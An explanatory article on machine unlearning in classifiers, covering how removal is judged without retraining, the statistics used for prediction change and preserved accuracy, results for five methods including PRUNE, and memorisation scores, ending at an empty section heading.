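# Machine unlearning judged without retraining: prediction change on the forget point against test accuracy

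## What unlearning is and why it is often judged without retraining

Machine unlearning is the removal of chosen training data's influence from a machine-learning model that has finished training. Deleting the data from storage leaves that influence in place, because the data helped set the model's parameters. Training a new model from scratch on the remaining data always works, but it is slow and expensive, so researchers have developed methods that edit the existing model instead. The proper check compares the edited model with the one that retraining would have produced. Evaluators who do not have a retrained model usually settle for measuring whether the prediction on the deleted example has changed and how much accuracy the model has kept on examples from outside its training data.

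### The data and the three models

A classifier is a model that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. Its output depends on its weights, which are adjustable numbers. A large neural network has millions or billions of them. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The standard procedure is stochastic gradient descent, in which each step uses a small random batch of examples and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch. Developers keep some examples, called the test data, out of training. The share of these that the model labels correctly is its test accuracy, which indicates how well it will do on new inputs.

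A removal request divides the training data in two. The examples whose influence must be removed form the forget set, or the forget point if there is only one. All the other examples form the retain set.

Unlearning involves three models. The original model is trained on all the data. The unlearned model is the original after an unlearning method has edited it. The retrained model is trained from scratch on the retain set alone, so the forget set has no influence on it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, list three aims that most methods share: the edit should take less computation than retraining, the unlearned model should resemble the retrained one, and it should be about as accurate on test data as the original. The second aim compares the unlearned model with the retrained model, and the third compares it with the original.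 If the forget set held useful examples, the retrained model will be a little less accurate than the original, so an unlearned model that matched it perfectly would fall slightly short of the third aim.

### Why people ask for removal

Privacy law is the most common reason for unlearning. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, and Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, point to similar provisions in California and Canada. It is less clear how such a right applies to a trained model. Gulati and Wunder (2026) observe in *Deletion You Can Check* that Article 17 of the GDPR motivates erasure but does not define how to test a model for what remains of a record.

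Such requests do occur in practice. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*, reproduce an email that one of them received from the UK Biobank, a collection of genetic and medical records from half a million volunteers. The UK Biobank told researchers to stop using the data of participants who had withdrawn. Researchers had already trained thousands of classifiers on the collection.

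Copyright holders have similar complaints about text and images that developers used without a licence. Developers may also want to remove data for their own reasons, such as when an attacker may have planted examples to corrupt the model (data poisoning) or when some of the data may be wrong. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) add in *Machine Unlearning* that removing the influence of outliers can improve a model's performance.

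Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have added another motive for unlearning: removing harmful knowledge, such as how to make a bomb. This fits the idea of unlearning less well. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that the word should cover only the deletion of a precisely specified set of training data. Someone who wants a model to lose bomb-making knowledge must first decide whether ordinary chemistry should go too, and no list of training examples can settle that policy choice. The distinction matters for evaluation because, when the forget set is a definite list, the correct answer is whatever retraining without that list would give, even if retraining takes too much computation to be practical.

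### What counts as having unlearned

Training starts from random weights and processes batches in random order, so two runs on identical data end with different weights. The distribution, meaning how likely the procedure is to produce each possible model, stays fixed. The standard definitions of unlearning therefore compare the distributions of unlearned and retrained models instead of requiring their weights to match.

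Write D for the full training data, F for the forget set and R for the retain set. Let A be the training procedure, so that A(D) is the original model and A(R) the retrained one, each a random draw. Let U be the unlearning method, which takes the original model and the forget set and returns the unlearned model. Exact unlearning, in the definition that Ginart and colleagues introduced for single points and later work extended to sets, holds when

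U(A(D), F) has the same distribution as A(R)

for every choice of training data and forget set. Any given kind of model is then exactly as likely to come from unlearning as from retraining. This is a property of the procedure, and nobody can read it off a single unlearned model.

Approximate unlearning allows a small gap. In the form that Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, use, a method achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every forget set F and every collection O of possible models,

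Pr[U(A(D), F) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(R) ∈ O] + δ

Pr[A(R) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), F) ∈ O] + δ

Here Pr[… ∈ O] is the probability that the resulting model falls in the collection O, and e is the constant, about 2.718. ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities. At ε = 0 the factor e^ε is 1, and at ε = 0.1 it is about 1.11. δ (delta) is an extra allowance, which Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) explain in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* as an upper limit on the chance that the bound on the ratio fails. For example, if ε is 0.1, δ is 0.01 and retraining produces a model in O 20 per cent of the time, the unlearning method must produce one between roughly 17 and 23 per cent of the time. When ε and δ are both zero, the condition becomes exact unlearning.

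Guo and colleagues also show why getting the weights close to the retrained ones is not enough. They take a linear model in which each training point affects a weight of its own, which is zero if the point was absent from training and non-zero if present. An edit that shrinks this weight almost to zero brings the model close to the retrained one, but anyone who inspects the weight can still tell that the point was there.

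Proofs that a method meets the (ε, δ) condition exist mainly for simple models. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) points out that most of these proofs need a convex loss, which roughly means a loss surface with a single valley. Neural networks do not have a convex loss. Georgiev and colleagues note that checking the condition directly for these networks would mean comparing distributions over millions or billions of weights, so evaluators test whether the models' outputs have properties they should have if the condition held.

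### The main families of method

Gradient ascent changes the weights to increase the loss on the forget set, whereas ordinary training decreases it. Random labelling trains the model on the forget set with randomly chosen labels. Fine-tuning on the retain set continues training on only those examples, in the hope that the model's fit to the forget set fades. Influence-function updates use the slope and curvature of the loss to estimate how the weights would differ if the forget set had been absent, then shift them by that amount. Sharded retraining, or SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), trains separate models on separate portions of the data and combines their predictions, so a deletion requires retraining only the model whose portion held the deleted point.

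SISA is the only one of these methods that gives exact unlearning for neural networks, and it has to be in place before the first training run. The problem of judging unlearning arises with the other methods, which start from a model that has already been trained.

### Why the retrained model is often missing

The most obvious obstacle to retraining is its cost. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimates that training Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in 2025, cost $490 million. Epoch AI's figures, updated on 5 November 2026, show training costs rising 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a comparable run one year later would cost about $1.7 billion. Most models cost far less to train, but retraining for every deletion request repeats the expense. A developer can instead collect requests and retrain once for the whole batch, though people then have to wait for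 their data to be erased.

Sharding reduces retraining time, though how much depends on the task. Bourtoule and colleagues split their data into 20 portions and measured the time to serve a handful of requests. SISA was 4.63 times faster than full retraining on a dataset of shopping records and 2.45 times faster on photographs of house numbers, with a loss of less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it was only 1.36 times faster and accuracy fell by 19.45 points, counting a prediction as correct if the true label was among the model's top five. Starting from a model already trained on other data recovered much of that loss. Each portion has to be large enough to train a decent model, which is difficult to achieve on hard tasks.

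Retraining merely to check a method meant to avoid it is also somewhat circular. Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021) ask in *Unrolling SGD* why anyone who had the retrained model would not simply use it. But researchers can retrain in a limited number of trial cases and apply the lessons to cases where they cannot. Gulati and Wunder do this with small language models, using retraining runs to test whether a measurement is trustworthy before they apply it to approximate methods. They concede that an evaluator who cannot carry out even a representative set of such runs will have weaker evidence.

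One retrained model would not be enough, because the definitions concern distributions and a single training run gives only one sample. Thudi and colleagues point out that even with the same starting weights and data order, tiny differences in how hardware rounds numbers can lead to different final weights. To estimate the distribution, an evaluator needs many retrained models and many unlearned ones, which multiplies the computation that already made retraining a problem. The training recipe matters too. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) does not treat its retrained reference as a gold standard, partly because it depends on one recipe and other valid models trained on the same retained data may exist.

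Sometimes developers cannot retrain at all. Xu and colleagues note that the training set may be inaccessible in federated learning, where phones or hospitals train a shared model without handing over their data. Yoon and colleagues mention developers who no longer have the original training pipeline or detailed records of where their data came from. Without such records, a developer may not know which examples belong in the retain set.

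Outsiders face a different difficulty, which is limited access to the model. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Towards Reliable Forgetting* that most machine-learning services run on the provider's own servers. A regulator might obtain the models from before and after the deletion, but an ordinary user can only send queries to whichever version is running and see its answers. Even if the provider did retrain from scratch, that would not be enough to convince such a user, because according to *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026), retraining cannot by itself demonstrate unlearning to an external observer.

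### Judging by two numbers

Without retraining, evaluators have to examine the unlearned model's behaviour. One common test is membership inference, which uses a model's outputs, often its confidence, to infer whether an example was in its training data. If removal succeeded, the test should not be able to distinguish the forget set from comparable examples that were never used in training.

The simpler and older practice is to measure accuracy. In *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, Kim, Cha and Kim (2025) describe the usual scores for image classifiers as accuracy on the forget set and on the retain set, along with versions of both on test data. Evaluators try to match a retrained model's scores if they have one, and otherwise tend to check only that accuracy moves in the desired direction. For example, *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) says that an effective method should substantially reduce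 accuracy on what it forgets and keep accuracy on the rest high. According to *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), researchers typically regard forgetting as successful when a model has low accuracy on the forget set, high accuracy on the retain set and little sign that the forget set was in its training data. Other kinds of checks also need no retrained model, such as the test of statistical dependence between two halves of the forget set in *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026).

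Without retraining, judging whether a model has unlearned a single forget point comes down to showing that its prediction on that point changed and its test accuracy did not. Both are easy to measure with the model before and after the edit, and both relate to something people care about. But neither compares the edited model with a retrained one. A classifier retrained without a deleted photograph may still label it correctly because it learned from thousands of similar ones. In that case, the prediction should change only slightly, and a large change would be a mistake.

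Prediction change on the forget point and test accuracy both depend on the same weights, so every step that changes the forget point's prediction can also change predictions on the test data. Improving one of these numbers often makes the other worse. Hayes and colleagues say there may be a trade-off between unlearning and accuracy, and that its extent depends on the setting. The aim is to raise the loss on the forget point only as far as retraining would, but Georgiev and colleagues note that gradient ascent keeps raising it without limit unless it is stopped.

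## The two measurements, and how five methods score on them

The prediction shift is the change that unlearning causes in the classifier's label probabilities for the forget point. Researchers reduce it to a single number in at least six ways. They measure preserved performance in fewer ways, nearly all of which average over many examples. The choice of statistic affects which methods look good.

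### Measuring the prediction shift

Suppose the forget point is a photograph of a cat and the model has three possible labels. Before unlearning, it gives cat a probability of 0.96, dog 0.03 and fox 0.01. Afterwards, the probabilities are 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05.

| Statistic | Calculation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | The label with the highest probability | Cat | Cat |
| Probability of the true label | Taken directly from the output | 0.96 | 0.60 |
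| Loss | Minus the natural logarithm of that probability | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| Margin | The true label's probability minus the highest of the others | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Distance between outputs | Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two lists | – | 0.66 |

The crudest statistic is the label flip, which records only whether the most probable label changed. In this example the label stayed the same, although the model became much less sure of its answer. The label flip can also miss a difference between two models. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues, 2026) describes a forget-set photograph of a bird that the original model labelled correctly with 99.9 per cent confidence. A retrained model labelled it a cat with 77.7 per cent confidence, and the unlearned model labelled it a cat with 90.1 per cent. Both models get the same score because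 both labels flipped, but the unlearned model is much more confident in the wrong answer.

Accuracy on the forget set is the share of forget points that the model still labels correctly. For a single point it can only be 0 or 100 per cent, so it is equivalent to the label flip. For larger sets it carries more information, but researchers disagree about which value is good. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) treats a lower value as better forgetting. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) uses the gap between this accuracy and the retrained model's as its main score. *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026) also aims for the retrained model's accuracy when the forget set is a random sample.

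*Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks* (Tsiolakis, Perifanis and colleagues, 2025) combines both ideas in one definition. It says the accuracy should be low, ideally as low as that of a model that never trained on the data, and describes this level as either random guessing or the model's normal performance on unseen examples. These are very different targets. With ten labels, random guessing is right 10 per cent of the time, whereas the retrained model of Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues correctly labelled 86.32 per cent of the 5,000 images in the forget set.

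High accuracy on the forget set therefore does not show that unlearning failed. Zuo, Tang and colleagues (2024) address this in *Machine Unlearning Through Fine-Grained Model Parameters Perturbation* by altering the forget images very slightly, so that the original model still labels them correctly but the unlearned model may not. They measure how much unlearning took place by the difference between the two models on the altered images. Accuracy figures also don't show which images a model gets wrong, so an unlearned model and a retrained one can have identical accuracy on the forget set while making different errors.

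The probability of the true label can show a change in the model's prediction even when the predicted label stays the same, but it makes differences near 1 look small. When it falls from 0.999 to 0.99, the model gives ten times as much probability to wrong labels. The loss makes this change easier to see, since it rises from 0.001 to 0.010. But the loss has no upper limit, so it can exaggerate differences when the probability is near 0. When the probability falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the loss doubles from 4.6 to 9.2, although the model had already all but ruled out the true label. For a single point, loss and probability hold the same information on different scales, but over a whole forget set, one or two extreme points can dominate the average loss.

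The margin shows how close a prediction is to flipping. It is positive when the true label scores highest and negative when another label scores higher. But it depends only on the true label and the highest-scoring other label. If the unlearned model in the example had given fox 0.35 and dog 0.05 instead of the reverse, the label, probability, loss and margin would all be the same as in the table. The distance between outputs would be 0.99 instead of 0.66, because the model gave fox a lower probability than dog before unlearning.

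That distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is a label's probability before unlearning and q its probability afterwards, the divergence is the sum of q × ln(q/p) over all the labels. Xue and colleagues list several studies that measure how far a model's outputs on the forgotten data have moved from the original's. Other researchers measure the distance from a retrained model instead. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues use KL divergence, *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* uses the related Jensen–Shannon divergence, and *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) uses a symmetric form of KL. In these comparisons a distance of zero means perfect agreement with the retrained model, but in a before-and-after comparison it means that the edit did nothing to this prediction. The before-and-after distance also has no direction, so it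 grows whether the edit makes the model less confident in the correct label or more confident.

Without a retrained model, none of these statistics has a target value. A fall from 0.96 to 0.60 could be too small, too large or right, and part of it could come from the randomness of further training. Xue and colleagues describe two other kinds of check, which measure how quickly the model relearns the forget points and how strongly its weights respond to them. These require extra training or access to the weights, so someone who can only query the model cannot use them.

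### Measuring preserved performance

The usual measures are retain accuracy (accuracy on the retain set) and test accuracy. *Learning with Unlearning* explains that they are used to check that a method has not reached the right accuracy on the forget set by damaging the model indiscriminately.

Retain accuracy is poorly suited to this, because a large network can fit nearly all of its training data. In the experiment by Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues, the original and retrained models both labelled every retained image correctly, even though their test accuracies differed by almost four points (89.87 and 85.91 per cent, respectively). Many unlearning methods also end with repair training on the retain set, which can restore accuracy on those examples without restoring it elsewhere.

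Test accuracy avoids this problem, but it averages over all kinds of input. Per-class accuracy, which is measured separately for each label, shows where the losses fall. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues report that test accuracy was 4.6 points lower in their best unlearned model than in the original. The fall was 9.4 points for cats and only 1.5 for ships. They suggest that the edit did more harm to labels that are easily confused. But a fall in per-class accuracy is evidence of damage only to the extent that retraining would not also have caused it. When the researchers trained a model without the forget set, which held an eighth of the training images, its accuracy on cats was 67.4 per cent, lower than the unlearned model's 68.9. They also trained it for fewer passes through the data, 35 against 50, which may account for some of the loss.

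### The resolution of test accuracy

Test data are a sample of the inputs a model might receive, so test accuracy is an estimate with sampling error. For an accuracy of p on n examples, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 90 per cent on 10,000 images, this is √(0.9 × 0.1/10,000) = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points. The model's accuracy on new images from the same source could easily be between 89.4 and 90.6 per cent.

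Suppose unlearning causes the model to misclassify ten test images that resemble the forget point. Anyone who sends the model similar images will get wrong answers, but test accuracy falls only from 90.00 to 89.90 per cent, a drop of a third of one standard error.

Running both models on the same images makes the comparison much less sensitive to the choice of images. The evaluator then compares how many images went from right to wrong with how many went from wrong to right. If ten got worse and none got better, the damage is obvious. But editing shared weights tends to move borderline images in both directions. If 60 got worse and 50 got better, the net loss is still ten images, with a standard error of about √110, or 10.5 images. An evaluator can't distinguish that loss from chance without looking separately at the images near the forget point.

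In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) deleted half of the couch images from the training data in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs with 100 labels. After an influence-function update, overall test accuracy was 0.6 points below the retrained model's, but accuracy on test images of couches was 17.6 points below, at 32.0 per cent against 49.6. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images for each label, so the loss on couches amounts to about 18 images, or 0.18 points of overall test accuracy. Overall accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.2 points across five retraining runs, so the loss on couches changed it by no more than the ordinary variation between runs.

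Measuring accuracy on a smaller group of images makes local damage easier to see, but the estimate is noisier. Across the same five retrained models, accuracy on couches had a standard deviation of 5.2 percentage points. Even a single label can be too broad a group when the forget set is one training example. CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten labels, has 1,000 test images per label. If unlearning made the model misclassify ten more cat images, accuracy on cats would fall by one percentage point, which is less than the standard error of about 1.3 points.

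A more targeted check groups images by their representation, the internal vector that a network computes for an input before its final prediction. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) ranks the test images of the remaining labels by how close their representations are to a forgotten label's average, then measures accuracy on the nearest 2, 5 and 10 per cent. Several methods with high overall accuracy did noticeably worse on these neighbours. The result seems to depend on whether the neighbours come from the test data. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues chose theirs from the retain set and found that a standard method was 0.31 points below retraining on them, compared with 0.49 points over the whole retain set. They think these images are easy to relearn during repair training because they sit among many similar ones.

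### Five methods on four datasets

In *PRUNE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared five unlearning methods using accuracy on the forget set, the retain set and the test data. They trained classifiers on four datasets: Purchase-20 (shopping records), HAR (motion-sensor readings from people doing six activities), MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. From each dataset, they randomly picked 100, 200, 300 or 500 training examples as the forget set. They counted a large fall in accuracy on the forget set as a success and any fall on the other data as a drawback.

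Two of the methods, full retraining and SISA, remove the forget points exactly. A third is an influence-function update. The fourth, Amnesiac unlearning, comes from Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020), in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, and requires the developer to prepare for deletion during training. The developer keeps a record of which examples were in each batch and how that batch changed the weights. To delete a point, the developer takes the final weights and subtracts the change from every batch that contained it. *Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty* (2022) writes this as

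new weights = θ − Σ 1[batch b contains a forget point] · Δ_b

where θ stands for the original model's weights, Δ_b is the change that batch b made, and the factor 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The sum covers every batch in the whole of training. A short period of repair training usually follows. The fifth method is PRUNE, which Li and colleagues designed. It leaves the original weights alone and adds a small extra network, or patch, that changes the model's answer on the forget points.

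The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, for one forget-set size on each dataset. A negative number means that accuracy rose.

| Dataset and forget set | Accuracy on | Retraining | SISA | Amnesiac | Influence update | PRUNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 300 points | Forget set | 1.33 | 0.33 | 97.67 | 7.34 | 98.00 |
| | Retained data | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.20 | 8.30 | 0.49 |
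| | Test data | −0.19 | −0.05 | 12.22 | 7.13 | 0.00 |
| HAR, 100 points | Forget set | 0.00 | 1.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 | 92.67 |
| | Retained data | −0.07 | 1.26 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| | Test data | −0.04 | 1.42 | 14.26 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Purchase-20, 300 points | Forget set | 1.67 | 1.66 | 99.33 | 8.34 | 95.00 |
| | Retained data | −0.10 | −0.34 | 0.96 | 19.40 | 0.74 |
| | Test data | −0.09 | −0.35 | 4.17 | 13.52 | 0.00 |
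| CIFAR-10, 300 points | Forget set | 9.67 | 0.22 | 95.50 | 12.59 | 89.83 |
| | Retained data | 1.05 | −0.07 | 6.66 | 14.11 | 3.94 |
| | Test data | 0.48 | −0.18 | 11.09 | 2.13 | 3.01 |

Retraining on MNIST lowered accuracy on the 300 forget points by 1.33 percentage points, or four images. The retrained model still recognised nearly all of these images, although it had never seen them. Amnesiac unlearning and PRUNE made the model wrong on almost the entire forget set. Amnesiac unlearning lost 12.22 percentage points of test accuracy, while PRUNE lost none. On CIFAR-10, where the network is larger and the task harder, PRUNE lost about three points.

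The influence-function update did badly on both measurements in several cases. With 300 Purchase-20 records to forget, test accuracy fell by 13.52 points, while accuracy on the forget set fell by only 8.34. The loss in test accuracy was also erratic. On HAR, it was 0.68 points with 100 forget points and 24.88 with 200.

Amnesiac unlearning loses accuracy partly because of the number of batches it undoes. Graves and colleagues found that accuracy stayed close to its original level when they reversed 1 per cent of batches or fewer, and dropped quickly beyond that. Training on MNIST's 60,000 images in batches of 128 takes 469 batches per pass through the data. A single forget point is in one of them, or 0.2 per cent, but 300 points scattered at random are in about 47 per cent. Undoing those batches also discards what the model learned from every other image in them. Graves and colleagues recommend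 the method for deleting small amounts of data, such as one person's record, and the forget sets in this comparison are much larger.

The HAR results show that accuracy on retained data can be misleading. Amnesiac unlearning lost 14.26 points on test data but only 0.77 on retained data, probably because the repair training used retained examples. An evaluator who looked only at retained data would conclude that PRUNE, which lost 1.10 points there, had done more harm.

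Even that loss may not be real, because Li and colleagues seem to have left the forget points in when they measured accuracy on retained data. On MNIST, PRUNE lowered that accuracy by 0.16, 0.32 and 0.49 percentage points for forget sets of 100, 200 and 300 points. Dividing the number of forget points that PRUNE made the model mislabel by all 60,000 training images gives the same figures. For HAR with 100 forget points, the same calculation gives 1.12, close to the reported 1.10. If the forget points were included, PRUNE did almost no harm to the other training examples in these cases. Their inclusion does not explain the much larger loss on CIFAR-10.

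Li and colleagues also ran a membership inference attack on forget sets of 100 points. After PRUNE, the attack identified 1.01 per cent of the MNIST forget points as training data, down from 92.90 per cent. After retraining, it still identified 83 per cent of them, and these were all false alarms because the retrained model never saw those points. Li and colleagues present this result as another way retraining fails to give data holders any evidence of deletion, but an attack with that many false alarms provides very little evidence of what a model trained on.

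PRUNE does not save much computation either, at least on MNIST. Li and colleagues report that forgetting 300 points took 83 per cent as long as training the model from scratch.

### How the patch works

PRUNE relies on a property of networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes a positive number through unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so for any input each unit is either on or off. All the inputs that switch the same units on and off form a region, within which the network's scores for the labels are linear functions of the input. The region's boundaries are flat, so N linear inequalities, a_i·x ≤ b_i, describe it completely. In an image network such as the one for CIFAR-10, PRUNE works only on the final, fully connected layers, so x is a representation of the image rather than the image itself.

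PRUNE first finds the region S that contains the forget point. It then picks a wrong label at random and looks for a linear function, m(x) = Cx + d, that makes this label score highest everywhere in S when added to the network's output. Many functions would do this, so PRUNE uses linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, to find the one whose largest value in S is as small as possible.

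Added to the network as it stands, m(x) would alter the output for every input. The third step therefore builds a switch that is on inside the region and off outside it. For each inequality, let u_i = b_i − a_i·x, which is positive or zero when the inequality holds. Then

n(u) = ReLU(λu + 1) − ReLU(λu)

is 1 when u is at least zero and 0 when u is below −1/λ, with a short slope in between. λ is a large number that sets how steep the slope is. The switch combines all N of these:

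n_S(x) = ReLU(n(u_1) + … + n(u_N) − N + 1)

If every inequality holds, the sum is N and the switch is 1. If x violates even one of them by more than 1/λ, the sum is at most N − 1 and the switch is 0. The finished patch is

c(x) = ReLU(m(x) + H·n_S(x) − H) − ReLU(−m(x) + H·n_S(x) − H)

where H is an upper limit on the size of m. With the switch at 1, both Hs cancel and the patch adds exactly m(x). With the switch at 0, both terms are zero and the patch adds nothing, provided m(x) has not grown larger than H.

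In their theorem for a single point, Li and colleagues state that a patch can change the model's label at any forget point without changing its output on any other training point. This requires that no other training point lie in the same region as the forget point, a condition missing from the theorem. The patch imposes the wrong label on everything in that region, so it would also change the label of a duplicate of the forget point. Li and colleagues report complete success on single points but give no figures, saying the tables would be boring.

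For larger forget sets, PRUNE sorts the points into clusters and builds one function m for the centre of each cluster. It checks which of the cluster's points this function flips and gives each of them its own switch. It then repeats this with the remaining points until it has flipped a percentage of the forget set, which the user sets in advance. Because it stops at that percentage, the falls in the table don't reach 100 per cent.

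### The argument for a visible change

Li and colleagues chose this design with the person who asks for deletion in mind. In their setup, a data holder wants a record removed, a model owner is supposed to remove it, and an auditor checks the result but can only query the model. Deletion costs the owner money, so the owner may be tempted to do nothing and claim the record is gone. Honest retraining will hardly change the model's answers on the deleted data, and doing nothing will not change them at all, so the two cases look nearly the same to the auditor.

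They conclude that successful unlearning should be visible. Their first criterion is that the model no longer labels the deleted point correctly, meaning that the margin is negative. Their second is that as few labels as possible change on the remaining data. A data holder can check the first without technical help by submitting the deleted record and seeing whether the answer is now wrong. The approach borrows from research on repairing neural networks, which uses similar patches to correct wrong answers.

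Exact retraining usually fails the first criterion, so the criterion does not measure whether the data's influence has gone. If each of the 300 forgotten MNIST digits belonged to a different person, about 296 of them could query a model retrained without their data and wrongly conclude that the owner had ignored their request. On CIFAR-10 the number would be around 270.

It also accepts models from which the owner has removed nothing. The original weights remain under the patch, and deleting the patch restores the original model exactly. Li and colleagues call their method certifiable, but they can certify only that the label has changed. Graves and colleagues were more cautious about their own results, warning that neither test accuracy nor the success of privacy attacks measures how much information about the deleted data a model has kept.

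The criterion makes sense for some requests. If the owner deletes every example of a label, a retrained model would not learn to predict that label, so retraining would also visibly change the prediction. Some people may also care mainly about the model's output, such as someone who wants a face-recognition system to stop naming them. A patch would satisfy that person, but so would a simple filter on the output.

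For a single record among many similar ones, a changed prediction is weak protection against the dishonest owner Li and colleagues have in mind. That owner could keep the original model, store a list of the deleted records, and return a wrong label whenever someone submits one.

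## How far predictions move when a point is truly removed

The target shift is how much the prediction on a forget point would change if the model were retrained without that point. It is small for most training examples and large for a minority, depending on how well the retained data support the same prediction.

### Random deletion

When a developer picks the forget set at random, a retrained model should do as well on it as on new data. Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?*, prove this for any training procedure.

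1. Assume that the training examples are independent draws from one population, such as all the photographs that a certain source might supply.
2. Choose which examples to forget at random, without looking at them. The choice then has nothing to do with their content, so the forgotten examples are still independent draws from the population.
3. Train a model on the retain set. This model depends only on the retained examples and the randomness of training, so it is independent of the forgotten examples.
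4. A fresh example from the population is also a draw that had no part in training. The retrained model is therefore exactly as likely to label a forgotten example correctly as a fresh one.
5. Average over the forget set. The expected accuracy on forgotten examples equals the retrained model's accuracy on the population, which test accuracy estimates.

Wu and colleagues deleted 5,000 random training images from CIFAR-10 and retrained. Averaged over three retrained models, accuracy was 94.75 per cent on the forgotten images, 94.35 per cent on the test images and 100 per cent on the retained images. Sampling error alone could easily explain the 0.4-point gap between the forgotten and test images.

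If the original model also fitted nearly all its training images, it should misclassify about one forgotten image in twenty after correct removal. Gradient ascent lowered accuracy on the forget set to 20.02 per cent, the lowest of the methods Wu and colleagues compared, but it also lowered accuracy on retained and test images to about 20 per cent. Fine-tuning on the retain set left accuracy on the forget set at 99.74 per cent, five points too high.

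Deleting a whole class breaks the second step of the proof, because the choice of which points to delete now depends on their labels. If a developer removes every photograph of a cat, no retained example has that label, and training only lowers the probability of "cat". Accuracy should therefore fall to about zero on both the forget set and test images of cats. With ten equally common labels, overall test accuracy would drop by about ten points even if the model's other answers stayed the same, so a fair test of preserved performance has to exclude cats.

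Partial deletion of a class falls between these cases. In Dolgova and Stich's experiment, models retrained without half the couch images still recognised about half the couches in the test data. Real removal requests may not be random either. If the people who withdraw from a medical study mostly have a rare condition, the retrained model may do much worse on their records than on new ones.

Even with random deletion, the proof gives only an average. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, it implies that about 19 in 20 forgotten images should keep their correct label, but not which ones.

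### The memorisation score

The memorisation score measures the target shift for one example at a time. For training example i, with the full training data D, it is

mem(i) = Pr[a model trained on D labels i correctly] − Pr[a model trained on D without i labels i correctly]

Both probabilities are taken over the randomness of training. If 99 per cent of models label a photograph correctly when it is in the training data and 95 per cent do so when it is not, its score is the difference, 0.04. A mislabelled photograph might score close to 1, because a model can reproduce its wrong label only by learning that particular photograph.

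As with random deletion, a typical left-out example behaves like a test example, so the average score is roughly training accuracy minus test accuracy, or about 0.06 for the CIFAR-10 network above. That average could come from a few images with scores near 1 and many with scores near 0, or from 50,000 images that all score 0.06.

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, explain that when an example has a low score, the original model's predictions on it already resemble the retrained model's, so unlearning is trivial or unnecessary. When the score is high, the two models' predictions differ a great deal, and the unlearning method has to change them substantially. Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *When unlearning is free*, use this to save computation. They estimate each point's influence, drop those with little influence from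 the forget set, and run the unlearning method on the rest. This cut running time by up to about half when they trimmed the retain set as well. They also confirmed that models retrained without the low-influence points still predict them well.

Measuring the score directly takes a great deal of computation. Estimating one example's score with a standard deviation of 0.1 takes about 100 training runs without that example, so a dataset of 50,000 examples would need about five million runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) used a design that needs fewer runs. They trained each model on a random 70 per cent of the data, then, for each example, compared the models that had trained on it with those that had not.

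They trained 4,000 models each for MNIST and CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet, using 70 per cent of the data for each model. With 4,000 models, each image is in the training set of about 2,800 and absent from about 1,200, so the same runs provide an estimate for every image. A smaller training set contains fewer images similar to any given one, so the scores are probably somewhat higher than they would be with all the data.

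About 32 per cent of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 images, or 36 per cent, scored above 0.25. Memorisation played a much smaller role on MNIST, which has many similar examples of each digit. This fits Li and colleagues' comparison, in which retraining on MNIST produced a near-zero shift. Feldman and Zhang inspected the images and found that those with low scores were typical of their class, while those with high scores were a mixture of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled ones.

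The right accuracy on a forget set therefore depends heavily on which examples are in it. Tang and Khanna (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, used these published scores to build forget sets of 3,000 CIFAR-100 images and retrained without them. The accuracies and combined scores they report imply that the retrained model labelled only about 3 per cent of the most memorised images correctly, but practically all of the least memorised ones. An unlearned model with 3 per cent accuracy on its forget set would match the retrained model if the set held the most memorised images, but would be far less accurate than the retrained model if it held the least memorised.

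The score is limited because it covers only one deletion at a time. Suppose the training data contain two copies of an unusual photograph. Each copy has a score near zero because removing one leaves the other in the data. Deleting both could change the prediction completely. A forget set of low-scoring examples may therefore have a large target shift, although Tang and Khanna's least memorised images did not.

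### What exact removal costs in test accuracy

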